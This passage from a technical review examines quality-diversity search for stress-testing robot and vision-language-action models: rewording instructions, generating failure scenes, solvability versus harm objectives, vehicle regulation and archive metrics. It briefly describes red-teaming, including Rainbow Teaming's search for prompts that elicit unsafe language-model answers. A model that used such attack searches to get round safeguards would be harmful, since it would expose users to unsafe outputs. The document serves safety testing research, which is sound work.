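| Original instruction | 97.4 | 62.2 | 94.6 | 93.8 |
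| Unseen, from Q-DIG | 63.9 | 47.6 | 76.4 | 88.9 |
| All instructions | 76.9 | 55.8 | 87.3 | 82.1 |
| **π0.5** | | | | |
| Original instruction | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Unseen, from Q-DIG | 67.5 | 71.9 | 74.8 | 73.4 |
| All instructions | 76.8 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| **GR00T N1.6** | | | | |
| Original instruction | 77.0 | 51.6 | 46.6 | 64.8 |
| Unseen, from Q-DIG | 33.7 | 42.4 | 33.6 | 55.1 |
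| All instructions | 33.9 | 42.5 | 36.8 | 49.4 |

Q-DIG improved the overall average of all three models, but it was clearly the best method only for GR00T. The three methods were nearly equal for π0.5, and ERT was ahead by five points for OpenVLA-OFT. Training on Q-DIG's instructions, which covered eight styles, did not make OpenVLA-OFT robust to wording in general. The model got much better at Q-DIG's own kind of instruction, but it barely changed on ERT's (66.2% before, 66.9% after) and got worse on Rephrase's (90.3% before, 84.7% after).

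Results on a second simulator, SimplerEnv, support the same conclusion. Success on unseen instructions rose from 37.0% to 52.2% with Q-DIG, 54.3% with ERT and 60.5% with plain rephrasing (Rephrase). Q-DIG came first only after Srikanth and colleagues excluded one of the five tasks, opening a drawer, which the original model often confused with similar tasks. They suggest that Rephrase harmed OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO because its instructions ignored what was in the scene. But Rephrase did best on SimplerEnv with the same type of model, so this cannot be the full explanation.

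*Red Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* also tested the instructions on a real arm, using OpenVLA-OFT trained on 50 real demonstrations. The arm succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with the original instruction, "push the coke can". The project page gives the wording of four alternatives, whose results ranged from 10 successes out of 10, for a list of short steps, to none, for "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container". In simulation, that last instruction had worked 4 times out of 10.

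After fine-tuning with other instructions from Q-DIG, the arm's successes with the "meticulously" instruction rose from 0 to 7 in 10 attempts, which is very unlikely to be luck even with so few attempts. A second unseen instruction improved from 8 to 9, a difference too small to be evidence by itself. Few people would use the phrase "aluminum beverage container" with a robot, and someone who did might want the can squeezed, not pushed. Q-DEG's solver keeps an instruction true when the objects move, but Q-DIG has no comparable guarantee that a new wording keeps the instruction's meaning.

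### Archives as training data

The *Hearthstone* archive showed designers which cards to weaken, and the robot-arm archive led to a change in a cost function. In both cases a person had to read the archive, understand the problem and fix it. With Q-DEG and Q-DIG, the archive goes into the training data, and the model may improve even if nobody knows why it failed. An archive search can serve as what Wang and colleagues call a "data engine", a system that keeps generating training data, unlike a fixed collection.

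Researchers had already used quality-diversity search to create training data for other kinds of model. The algorithm in *Quality-Diversity Generative Sampling for Learning with Synthetic Data* (2023) searches the outputs of a generative model and returns the archive as a dataset. *SPARQ* (2025) uses a similar search to write practice problems for language models, covering a range of skills and difficulty levels.

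In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) filled an archive with prompts that get language models to give unsafe answers, sorted by type of risk and style of attack. They proposed using the archive for both diagnosis and training. Fine-tuning a model on such prompts cut the success rate of unseen prompts from 92% to 0.3%, but when they ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, the success rate still reached 39%.

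The two robot studies report no such second search. Their test scenes and instructions all came from attacks on the original models, so the 81.81% for π0.5 measures how well the model now handles problems like those already found. A new search might find other problems, and the losses on the default tasks suggest that training may even have created some. Computation is an obstacle because every candidate needs several simulated attempts by a large model. Srikanth and colleagues had enough for only 3 to 12 rounds of search per task.

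They propose predicting outcomes to save attempts, as Bhatt and colleagues had done for mazes and the labelling robot. A group of software testers has tried this on vision-language-action models, without an archive of cells. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, train a simple classifier on the scenes tested so far, and one version of their method then gives each new candidate the score

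α × predicted chance of failure + (1 − α) × distance from earlier scenes

The weight α grows from near 0 to 0.85 during the run, so the search starts by spreading out and later concentrates on likely failures. In a task where the robot picks up one of seven objects, the same GR00T N1.6 model had a success rate of 64.4% on scenes selected by a comparison method and 34.7% on scenes selected by this search. To use these scenes as training data, a developer would still have to find out which failures the model could learn to avoid.

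## What the playability requirement became in safety testing

A developer who wants to retrain a robot on its failures has to know which of them the robot could have avoided. A game level was known to be playable if the program playing it could complete it. Testers look for scenarios in which the program fails, so the safety studies needed other criteria for choosing which scenarios to include.

| Scenarios | What made one admissible | What remained uncertain |
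|---|---|---|
| Mario scenes | A path-finding program completes the scene | Whether people could finish it, and whether the scenes it fails are impossible |
| Zelda levels | Formal constraints: one player, one key, one door, open paths | Whether a player would survive the enemies |
| Kitchens | Formal constraints and, in the failure search, a better-informed robot that does well | Whether the tested robot could have guessed the human's subtask |
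| Joystick-controlled arm | Bottles stay within a reachable range | Whether the bottles overlap |
| Mazes | A path from start to goal exists | Whether an agent that sees only 25 squares could find it |
| Football positions | A reference policy does better from the same position | Whether the position ever arises in a match |
| Roads for a simulated car | Constraints on the road's shape | Whether any driver could take the bends |
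| Q-DEG's scenes | The instruction fits the scene, and the tested model succeeds at least once in four attempts | Whether the scenes it always fails are impossible |
| Q-DIG's instructions | The tested model has mixed results | Whether the new wording still asks for the same task |

Some of these rules exclude a scenario. Others, such as the comparison with a reference policy in football, only give it a low score, so almost any scenario that exposes a real mistake will replace it in its cell.

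In the Mario work with a neural network, the search's objective was level completion. Nikolaidis gives two reasons for later moving the playability check into a separate repair step. A designer may want to use the objective for something else, such as the team's performance, and a search that finds valid scenarios by trial and error runs many simulations on broken ones. A tester has little choice but to separate the check from the objective, because a search can't reward a program for both finishing and failing.

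Q-DEG partly returns to the Mario rule, since the tested model's own success again shows that a scene is possible. Which scenes it shows to be possible depends heavily on the model. Among the scenes that Zhao and colleagues sampled evenly, π0.5 had mixed results on more than a fifth and π0-FAST had none with mixed results, although both models controlled the same simulated arm in scenes drawn from the same ranges. Many of the scenes that π0-FAST always failed were therefore almost certainly possible for the arm.

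### Four meanings of "playable"

The word "playable" covered at least four properties that a test scenario can have separately:

- A scenario is valid if it is a well-formed example of the task. The kitchen contains a pot, no two objects overlap, and the instruction fits the scene.
- It is solvable if some specified agent or planner could succeed in it.
- It is realistic if something like it could happen where people will use the system.
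- It is fair if one could reasonably expect the tested policy to succeed, given what it can sense and do.

Game researchers mostly didn't need to distinguish between validity, solvability, realism and fairness. If a program finishes a Mario scene, the scene is both valid and solvable. Because Mario's world is fictional, realism means little more than resemblance to levels that people have made. Fairness to the program wasn't a concern, because the designers were judging the level.

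For robots, a scenario often has some of the four properties but lacks others. A scene with a pot out of the robot's reach is realistic, because people often leave pots in such places, but it is not solvable. Nikolaidis, who warns that random sampling may produce such scenes, discusses them under realism. Most of the house numbers that Sinvad generated looked like real digits but no longer matched their labels, so they were realistic but invalid.

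A scenario can also be solvable but unfair, like the kitchen with the onions and the dishes at the end of the same corridor. Success by a reference policy with the same information as the tested one, such as an earlier version of the TiZero football team, is better evidence of fairness. One success by the tested model is also good evidence, unless it was luck.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis describe a user who keeps pushing the joystick in the wrong direction, which is unrealistic and probably unfair too. They say such extreme scenarios are easy to find but unlikely to occur. Their simulated user could stray only a few centimetres from a straight path, which kept this case out of the search.

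### Should a tester exclude impossible scenarios?

The argument for a solvability requirement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A failure test should tell the tester something about the policy.
2. In an impossible scenario, every policy fails.
3. A result that every policy would share tells the tester nothing about any one of them.
4. The search should therefore exclude impossible scenarios.

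This works well for a kitchen without a pot, which would also hold its cell permanently, like the walled-off Mario level.

The argument works less well when a robot's path is blocked. Suppose a hospital robot has two minutes to take a trolley of linen to a ward, and a bed blocks the only corridor. No policy can make the delivery, but different policies might still behave very differently.

| Policy | Delivery | Behaviour at the bed |
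|---|---|---|
| A | Fails | Stops two metres away and calls for help |
| B | Fails | Keeps nudging the bed |
| C | Fails | Drives into the bed at walking speed |

All three get the same delivery score, and all have zero regret because even the best possible policy couldn't deliver the linen. Yet any hospital would choose A over C, especially if there were a patient in the bed. The second premise holds only for the delivery, not for everything else that happens in the corridor. If the search excludes this scenario because the task is unsolvable, the tester misses a case where the right behaviour is to stop safely and some policies don't.

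The dropped pot of boiling water in Nikolaidis's example may be such a case. The arm had reached its torque limits, and perhaps no policy could have used it to move the pot that far. If so, the robot should have left the pot alone or asked the user to empty it, and a strict solvability rule would exclude an accident that the method is supposed to prevent.

### Making harm the objective

A defender of the requirement can reply that the tester chose the wrong objective. If the objective is to minimize the speed at which the robot hits something, policy A achieves the best possible result, zero, and policy C does much worse. The blocked corridor is then solvable, because the task is to avoid harm and a robot can do that by stopping. The requirement still applies in a modified form: the search should exclude only scenarios in which every policy would do the same harm.

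This reply seems right, but a tester who adopts it has to change the constraints as well as the objective. The checks in the first table mostly concern finishing the task. A repair program that requires an open path would move the bed out of the way before any policy entered the corridor, so the search for harm would never include the blocked corridor. The tester would have to drop that constraint and keep the ones that rule out nonsensical layouts, such as two objects in the same place.

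Few of the studies made harm the objective. The clearest case is Rainbow Teaming, which searched for prompts that get language models to give unsafe answers. A model does well there by refusing the prompt, much as the hospital robot does well by stopping. DeepHyperion, which varied roads for a simulated car, nearly made harm its objective, since it measured how close the car came to leaving its lane. In the football search, the bad outcome was conceding a goal, which is hardly harmful.

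Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared two ways of helping a person steer a robot arm. They used collision as a measure, but the objective was still time, so each cell in the half of the archive reserved for crashes kept the run that took the longest rather than the one with the hardest crash. They mention the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle as another possible objective but did not use it.

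Even so, the collision measure mattered a great deal. In the archived scenarios without a crash, runs averaged 7.95 seconds with linear blending and 6.70 seconds with the 2015 program. From these times alone, blending looks a little slow, but the many crashes in the other half of its archive show that it can be dangerous.

The kitchen and labelling studies scored only how much work the team finished and how quickly. Q-DEG and Q-DIG record only whether the robot succeeded or failed, so an arm that knocks a bowl off the table gets the same score as one that stops above the wrong spot.

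Harm can't replace task performance as the measure in every scenario, because a robot that never moves would do very well on most tests of harm. One solution would be to keep two groups in each cell, as constrained MAP-Elites does. Scenarios that a reference solver completes would compete on how badly the tested policy does the task, and the rest would compete on how much avoidable harm the policy does.

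### What Q-DEG's rule passes over

Q-DEG's score is the share of four attempts that fail, or zero if all four fail. Three failures therefore give the highest score, 0.75, and four failures score the same as none.

Let q be the true probability that the model fails in a given scene, and suppose the attempts are independent. Without the exception, the average score would be q. The exception turns a score of 1 into 0 whenever all four attempts fail, which happens with probability q⁴, so

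expected score = q − q⁴

The slope of this curve is 1 − 4q³, which is zero when q is the cube root of ¼, or about 0.63. The expected score peaks there at about 0.47, then falls as the model gets less reliable.

| True failure rate | Chance that all four attempts fail | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 6% | 0.44 |
| 0.63 | 16% | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 32% | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 66% | 0.24 |
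| 0.97 | 89% | 0.08 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0 |

A scene where the robot fails 90% of the time scores about the same, on average, as one where it fails 25% of the time. A scene where it always fails scores the same as one where it always succeeds.

Some reliable failures still get into the archive by luck. A scene with a failure rate of 0.9 has a 29% chance of exactly three failures, which gives it the top score of 0.75. But two times out of three it scores zero, and nothing then steers the search toward similar scenes.

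The rule makes sense for collecting training data, because the model can't imitate a success it never had, and scenes with a few successes give it examples of tasks it can nearly do. It is badly suited to safety testing, because a developer would want to know first about the possible scenes in which the robot almost always fails, and the resulting archive is a poor guide to those.

More attempts per scene would help. With ten attempts, the expected score at a failure rate of 0.9 rises to about 0.55, and the peak moves to about 0.77. But the budget of 3,200 attempts would cover 320 scenes instead of 800.

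Another option is to set aside the scenes with four failures and have a different solver try them. Zhao and colleagues already had people record demonstrations in simulation for their test on a physical arm, so a person could also try a sample of these scenes. Any scene the person completed would be a confirmed failure of the model, and the recordings would supply the missing training examples.

Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation that their method doesn't use failed attempts, which contain information about what to avoid. They suggest training on pairs of successful and failed attempts. This would make more use of scenes with mixed results, but it wouldn't help with scenes where all four attempts fail, because there is no success to pair with a failure.

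### Realism from human-made examples

The solvability checks don't make a scenario realistic. For the kitchens, Fontaine and colleagues tried to get realism from a neural network trained on human-made levels. Such a network can learn the many conventions that designers follow but nobody has written down as constraints.

However, the examples came from a video game whose designers made the kitchens awkward on purpose. A new kitchen that resembles them is realistic as a level of *Overcooked*, but it may not resemble a kitchen where anyone would install a robot. Nikolaidis writes of matching "the style of real-world examples", which would be a fair description if the network had learned from floor plans or scans of people's homes. The method would run the same way on such data, but the studies of Mario, *Zelda* and *Overcooked* don't show how well it would perform.

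Learning from examples also limits what the search can find, as it probably did with coins in the Mario scenes. A network trained to imitate typical layouts tends to make it hard to reach the unusual ones a tester is looking for. With only 77 example kitchens, even an ordinary arrangement could easily be missing from the training data.

The network also covers only the room, so the simulated human still followed hand-written rules, with the gaps described earlier. Nikolaidis lists the realism of simulated people as an open problem and hopes to search over compact descriptions of behaviour learned from real people.

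Fontaine and Nikolaidis used no examples for the robot arm and left realism to future work. One of their suggestions, taken from research on training exercises for people, is to ask judges to tell generated scenarios from human-written ones. A scenario that passes this test looks plausible but may still be rare, and a real scene, such as a table after a party, might well fail. The test also makes human-written scenarios the standard, although Fontaine and Nikolaidis had reason to distrust them.

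### Preventable collisions in vehicle rules

Vehicle regulators have had to decide which events count as failures of an automated system. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out their decision for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h in the amended version. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

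The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex separates preventable from unpreventable critical traffic scenarios based on the simulated performance of a "competent and careful human driver". *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two models for making this distinction when a vehicle ahead on a motorway cuts in, moves out of the lane or brakes suddenly.

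In one of the models, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach full strength. This driver is a reference solver with deliberately human limits, so the line between preventable and unpreventable collisions is based more on fairness than on what is physically possible. According to the United Nations text, an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that count as unpreventable by human standards. The modelled driver also only brakes, so a collision that a driver could avoid by steering may be classed as unpreventable.

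For a slower vehicle that cuts in, the main text sets the line with a formula. The system must avoid a collision if

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second and time is in seconds. The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 works as a short delay. If the automated car is 30 km/h faster, v is about 8.3 and the limit is 1.04 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 8.7 metres. The gap counts from the moment when the other vehicle's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The rule also assumes that the other vehicle holds its speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

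If the other vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead, a collision is the system's failure. If it cuts in 7 metres ahead, the formula doesn't require the system to avoid a collision, but the system still must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy. In conditions that the specific rules don't cover, it must reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. If a vehicle comes towards it in its own lane, it must try to lessen the effects of a possible collision. A search limited to solvable scenarios would exclude such cases, even though one system might hit the other vehicle twice as fast as another system would.

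The regulation also requires the system to be able to stop completely behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, from any speed at which it operates. If the human driver doesn't take over when asked, the system must bring the car to a standstill in the place that minimises risk under the circumstances. In both cases the car passes the test even though it doesn't complete its journey.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted a broader rule for automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Regulation 185. UN News (2026) reports that the rule requires these systems to match or exceed a competent human driver, and requires manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-road trials. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers should explain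 how they determine and apply this concept, and the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better.

This flexibility is understandable, because a model of motorway braking is of little use at a crowded junction. But it means two manufacturers could classify the same collision differently. It also gives manufacturers a say in choosing the reference driver against which regulators judge their systems.

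## What an archive's diversity says about failures

A tester's choice of measures and cell sizes affects which failures count as different, just as the choice of reference driver affects which collisions count as failures.

Four assumptions that are usually safe for an archive of game levels are much less safe for an archive of failures. The first is that the designer knows which differences matter. The second is that levels in different cells differ in a way that players will notice. The third is that an empty cell shows a limit of the game or the generator. The fourth is that every cell is worth filling, because it gives the designer another kind of level to choose from.

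### A failure that no measure described

Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose the measures for their robot arm because they expected erratic steering and bottles placed close together to make it fail. They found their most surprising failure by replaying elites from different parts of the archive. The arm stopped at the nearer of two bottles because the bottles stood in a line, but none of the measures described alignment.

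The measures still helped expose this failure. Users who steer almost perfectly should have little trouble, so a timeout in their part of the grid stood out. The same failure would have been hard to spot among erratic users, because so many of their timeouts had a more obvious explanation.

A failing cell in the coloured grid means only that at least one scenario of its kind fails. Each cell covers a 1.3-centimetre range of distances but every direction from one bottle to the other, and it keeps only the worst case found. Suppose that, with a steady user, the arm gets stuck only when the wanted bottle is behind the other one, within 15 degrees of the arm's line of approach. If all directions are equally likely, this happens in one arrangement out of 12. The cell would still show a timeout, and a reader who doesn't replay the elites might conclude that the arm can't handle bottles at this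 distance.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend testing in rounds. A tester searches with some initial measures, examines the failures, uses them to define new measures and searches again. For the arm, they suggest measuring how closely the bottles line up. This approach is sensible, but it depends on the first round finding the failure by chance.

After choosing what to measure, researchers still have to decide how to divide it into cells. The arm study's rationality measure has no natural maximum, so the grid stopped at 1,000, and elites piled up at that edge. Gravina and colleagues had already called the choice of measures a core challenge in games. Coarse cells can hide interesting solutions, fine cells are hard to fill, and every extra measure makes the space harder to explore.

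### Counting cells and counting causes

Mazouni and colleagues argue that testers should look for informative, varied faults rather than as many similar crashes as possible. They suggest treating this variety as a kind of test coverage, which is otherwise hard to define for a neural network. They measure variety in how the policy behaves, reasoning that varied behaviour among failing runs implies varied bad decisions.

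The number of failure cells in an archive can exceed the number of problems a programmer has to fix. With the arm, one change to the cost function fixed both the in-line failure and a failure with an erratic user elsewhere on the grid.

Failures with different causes can also fall in the same cell, which keeps only one of them. All the arm's timeouts score the same, so the first one to reach a cell stays there and the search discards later ones, whatever caused them. A developer who fixes the problem behind the elite may find on the next search that the cell still contains a failure with another cause. Q-DEG partly avoids this loss because it also collects training examples from scenes that aren't elites.

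*ProbeAgent* (2026) presents a method for diagnosing AI agents. It defines a failure as one diagnosed error in one run, and a failure mode as a description of a pattern together with failures that support it and a separate set of contrasting failures. The method also builds new tests to see whether an error recurs.

For the arm, the description might be "becomes too sure that the user wants the nearest object". The in-line and erratic-user failures would support it. The failure in which the arm wavered when a single bottle stood behind an obstacle would contrast with them, since the arm couldn't have mistaken the target there. Someone still has to do this kind of analysis, but an archive can supply the examples.

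Grouping similar runs takes less work than finding the cause of each failure. *DreamTest* clusters recordings of runs and compares how many clusters each search method reaches, so small variations on a known failure add nothing to the count. This is better than counting failures, but the similarity of two recordings doesn't show whether the failures share a cause. The arm follows a very different path with a steady user than with an erratic one, so a clustering algorithm would probably have separated the two failures that had the same fix.

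### Empty cells and cells that look safe

The rules of the game made it impossible to fill some of the cells that the 2019 Mario search left empty. For instance, Gravina and colleagues point out that a player can't kill an enemy without jumping.

In the arm study, many cells were empty because the search was weak. On the 2,525-cell grid of distance and rationality, MAP-Elites filled about 1,000 more cells on average than random sampling, so at least that many of the cells random sampling left empty could be filled. The 37% that MAP-Elites left empty could be impossible to fill, or a better search might fill them.

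Filled cells without a failure are more misleading because they look safe, but they show only that nothing the search tried there failed. A later, stronger search found timeouts in a part of the joystick grid that had looked safe in 2020.

How confident we can be in such a cell depends partly on how often the search tried it. In the arm study, 10,000 scenarios were spread over about 1,590 filled cells, an average of roughly six per cell. If one in 12 of a cell's arrangements fails, six random tries will miss every failure 59% of the time, since (11/12)⁶ is about 0.59. MAP-Elites doesn't draw its tries at random, so the real figure would differ, but six is clearly too few to call a cell safe. An archive could easily store the number of tries next to each elite.

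A scenario may not reliably belong to its cell. Mazouni and colleagues fixed all the randomness in their simulations, so each test always produced the same run. But when people or robots act partly at random, a scenario's measures change from run to run, as they did in the kitchens once the simulated human became noisy. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest running such scenarios several times and averaging the score and the measures, though the same number of runs then tests fewer scenarios.

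### Two cells weighted by harm

A game designer decides how often players meet each kind of level, so giving every cell in the archive equal weight suits level design. The designer can use a strange level, such as one with no enemies and a sky full of coins, just once as a bonus stage. A tester cannot control how often each situation occurs, because that depends on the robot's users and surroundings.

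Suppose a developer tests two versions of a robot that clears tables. The archive has two cells, and the objective is the share of attempts that fail. For simplicity, every scenario in a cell has the same failure rate as that cell's elite. In invented units, a dropped plastic cup counts as 1 unit of harm and a scald counts as 100.

| | Crowded table, plastic cups | Hot drink beside a person | QD-score |
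|---|---|---|---|
| How often it occurs, per 1,000 jobs | 10 | 50 | |
| Harm per failure | 1 | 100 | |
| Failure rate, version A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Failure rate, version B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Version A's archive has the higher QD-score, so a tester who relied on that number would think version A more dangerous. The expected harm per 1,000 jobs is

version A: 10 × 0.9 × 1 + 50 × 0.1 × 100 = 509

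version B: 10 × 0.2 × 1 + 50 × 0.4 × 100 = 2,002

Version B does about four times as much harm as version A. The ranking would reverse even if all failures were equally harmful, because version A fails 14 times in these 1,000 jobs and version B fails 22 times.

In general,

expected harm = sum over cells of (frequency × average failure rate × harm per failure)

The QD-score doesn't account for how often each kind of scenario occurs or how much harm it does. It also counts only the worst case in each cell, whereas expected harm is an average. Multiplying each elite's score by the frequency of its cell would therefore overstate the danger. To estimate expected harm, a tester also has to sample ordinary scenarios from each cell.

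Most of the robot studies used the QD-score to compare search methods on the same robot. It suits this purpose because a higher score means that the search found more failures or worse ones. Using it to compare different robots is problematic.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing accounts for likelihood during the search. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. A search can nearly always find a collision like this, so they look for the most probable failure.

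The method needs a simulator and a probability for each disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's sudden step. A learning agent chooses the disturbances one step at a time and tries to make the tested system fail. It earns a reward according to three rules:

- At each step, it gets the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it gets a fixed bonus, which may be zero.
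- If the run ends without a failure, it loses an amount that grows with how far the system was from failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent learns to cause a failure through the most probable sequence it can find. Suppose a simulated car can hit a pedestrian in two ways. In the first, the pedestrian walks a little faster than usual for three steps, each with a probability of 0.2. In the second, the pedestrian takes two normal steps, each with a probability of 0.9, and then leaps forward, with a probability of 0.001. The first sequence has a probability of 0.008 and the second 0.00081, so the agent learns to produce the first.

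Adaptive stress testing can treat the simulator as a black box, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, to find the most likely near-collisions in mid-air, and gave the results to its developers. They also built a version that looks for cases where a new system fails and an older one doesn't, much as the football search compares a policy with reference policies. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still describes adaptive stress testing as a way to find likely failures.

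In the original version of adaptive stress testing, once the agent has found a failure, it tries only to make the sequence more probable, so a light scrape counts the same as a fatal crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward to account for severity as well as likelihood.

An agent rewarded for choosing likely disturbances may also learn to choose only those and never cause a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. A penalty based on how close the agent came to causing a failure helps, but not every task has an obvious way to measure this. They instead used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for hard exploration problems, and it found collisions between a simulated car and a pedestrian where other learning methods found none.

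The most likely single sequence also may not belong to the most likely kind of failure. If 1,000 sequences lead to one kind of failure, each with a probability of one in a million, that kind has a total probability of one in 1,000. Another kind might have a single sequence with a probability of one in 100,000. A search for the most likely sequence would return the second kind, although the first is 100 times as common.

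Adaptive stress testing makes most sense when developers have good records of the disturbances and must decide what to fix first. An archive is more useful when nobody has a trustworthy model of the disturbances, as when people steer a robot arm by joystick. Fontaine and Nikolaidis add that simulations based on a model of typical users are unlikely to reveal failures that the model leaves out or makes very rare. An archive also remains usable if the probabilities change. For example, a company that first sells its arm to trained technicians and later to people with tremors can give the same cells new weights.

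The two approaches are compatible. A tester with a reasonable probability model could admit only failures to the archive and keep the most likely one found for each cell. This would collect the most likely failures found of many kinds, though the tester would still have to choose the measures.

### Measures taken from a model's activations

Someone testing a large robot model may not know what to measure. Zhao and colleagues took Q-DEG's measures from the model's activations in the layer just before the model produces an action. They call these activations the model's "first impression" of the scene. There are 1,024 to 4,096 of them, depending on the model. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduces them to two numbers.

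These two components account for about half of the variance in the activations. That is a lot for two numbers out of thousands, but the grid leaves out the other half. The features that vary most may also matter little to the task. Changing the table's colour might alter the activations a great deal, while a small shift of the bowl might alter them very little but make the robot miss. The grid would then separate the colours but put bowl positions where the robot succeeds in the same cell as positions where it fails. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction may discard information relevant to the task.

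The two directions were chosen using scenes close to the default ones, but the search then moved further away, to scenes where other directions may matter more. The activations come from the start of an attempt, so they can't reflect anything that goes wrong later, such as a bowl slipping out of the gripper.

The grid is also very large for the number of tests, since the 800 scenes in the budget can fill at most 8% of it. If the scenes landed on the grid at random, they would occupy about 769 cells, and only about 31 scenes would land in a cell that already held an elite. Real scenes cluster, so more of them would compete for the same cells, but that would leave even more cells empty, and empty cells provide no information about the model.

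Q-DEG can still serve its main purpose, collecting varied training scenes, despite these problems. For diagnosis, though, the activations are a worse choice than the arm's measures. A developer knows what it means for bottles to be 8 centimetres apart, but would have to look at the scenes in the corresponding part of the grid to learn what it means for a model's first component to be 0.3.

### Measures taken from behaviour

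A different way to avoid choosing measures by hand is to derive them from everything an agent does. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start from how often a policy visits each combination of situation and action. For a situation s and an action a, this frequency is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × sum over t of γᵗ × P(situation s and action a at time t)

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Under standard assumptions, two policies with the same frequencies are the same policy, so the frequencies describe behaviour completely.

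There are also far too many combinations of state and action to use their frequencies as measures. AutoQD therefore turns each combination into a list of numbers with a fixed random formula and averages the lists over a policy's runs. The distance between two policies' averages approximates the difference between their frequencies. A version of principal component analysis that gives better policies more weight then reduces the averages to a few measures. AutoQD recalculates these measures periodically as the archive grows.

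Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared it with five other methods on six simulated control tasks, mostly involving walking and swimming robots. One of the five used measures that experts had designed for each task. The table shows three of the tasks. All QD-scores are in units of 10,000 and come from grids based on the experts' measures. "Effective variety" is an estimate of how many truly distinct policies a collection contains, scaled by their quality.

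| Task | QD-score, experts' measures | QD-score, AutoQD | Effective variety, experts' measures | Effective variety, AutoQD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 182.6 | 361.4 | 39.4 | 60.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 24.9 | 30.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d | 11.4 | 18.4 | 9.1 | 7.2 |

AutoQD had the highest QD-score on all six tasks, even though the method using the experts' measures searched the same grid used to compute the score. AutoQD also had the highest effective variety on four of the tasks. On HalfCheetah, it found many policies that slid slowly forward with small joint movements. On Walker2d, it gave too much weight to the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. Each average comes from only three runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

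These experiments varied the policy and kept the task fixed, whereas a failure test keeps the policy fixed and varies the scenario. A tester could calculate the same kind of average for one robot in many scenarios, but the scenarios would have to be comparable, and moving a bottle changes what the robot encounters even if its policy stays the same. Highly random environments also need many runs for a good estimate. The measures would still describe what the robot did, not why, so the arm's two failures would look as different under AutoQD as they did on the original grid, even though one fix cures both.

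### An archive without cells

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, keep the measures and remove the grid. They treat each solution as a lamp whose brightness is its objective value. At a point b in the space of measures, the brightness is

v(b) = the largest value of fₙ × e^(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²) over all solutions n

where fₙ is the objective value of solution n, bₙ is its position and σ sets how far its light reaches. The Soft QD score is the total brightness over the whole space.

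An example with one measure shows how this changes the counting. A grid has two cells, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. Every failure has an objective value of 1, and σ is 0.1. The last column gives the total brightness relative to that of a single failure, ignoring the ends of the range.

| Positions of two failures | QD-score on the grid | Soft QD score, relative to one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 2 | 1.08 |
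| 0.05 and 0.45 | 1 | 1.95 |

The grid counts two nearly identical failures as two if a cell boundary runs between them, and two very different failures as one if they share a cell. The Soft QD score fixes this, but someone still has to choose its setting σ, an arbitrary threshold for how different two failures must be to count as distinct.

Removing the grid helps most when there are many measures, because the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of measures. SQUAD, the search algorithm built on this idea, moves a fixed number of solutions towards higher objective values while pushing similar ones apart. On an artificial problem, the best grid-based methods were slightly ahead with four measures, but SQUAD had the highest average with 16, though its lead in QD-score over the best grid-based method was not statistically significant. On a harder task with seven measures,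 generating varied images of a film detective, SQUAD's QD-score was 2,550, compared with 390 for the next-best method.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a method of this kind could let Q-DEG use the full activations instead of two components. SQUAD would need changes to work there, because it has to calculate how a small change to a solution alters the objective and the measures. A simulated robot that either picks up the bowl or doesn't gives no such gradient. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis list this as a limitation and propose using estimated gradients or evolutionary search instead.

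### Which entries last

The grid and the lamps don't determine how to use a limited number of simulations. MAP-Elites picks parents at random, and it seems wasteful to keep altering solutions that produce nothing useful. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues, November 2026) looked for signs that a parent's offspring will stay in the archive.

The algorithm ranks each solution by its average distance, in the space of measures, from the three nearest solutions that are at least as good, instead of dividing the archive into cells. After every round, it keeps the highest-ranked solutions up to a fixed number, so a new solution can displace an older one at any time.

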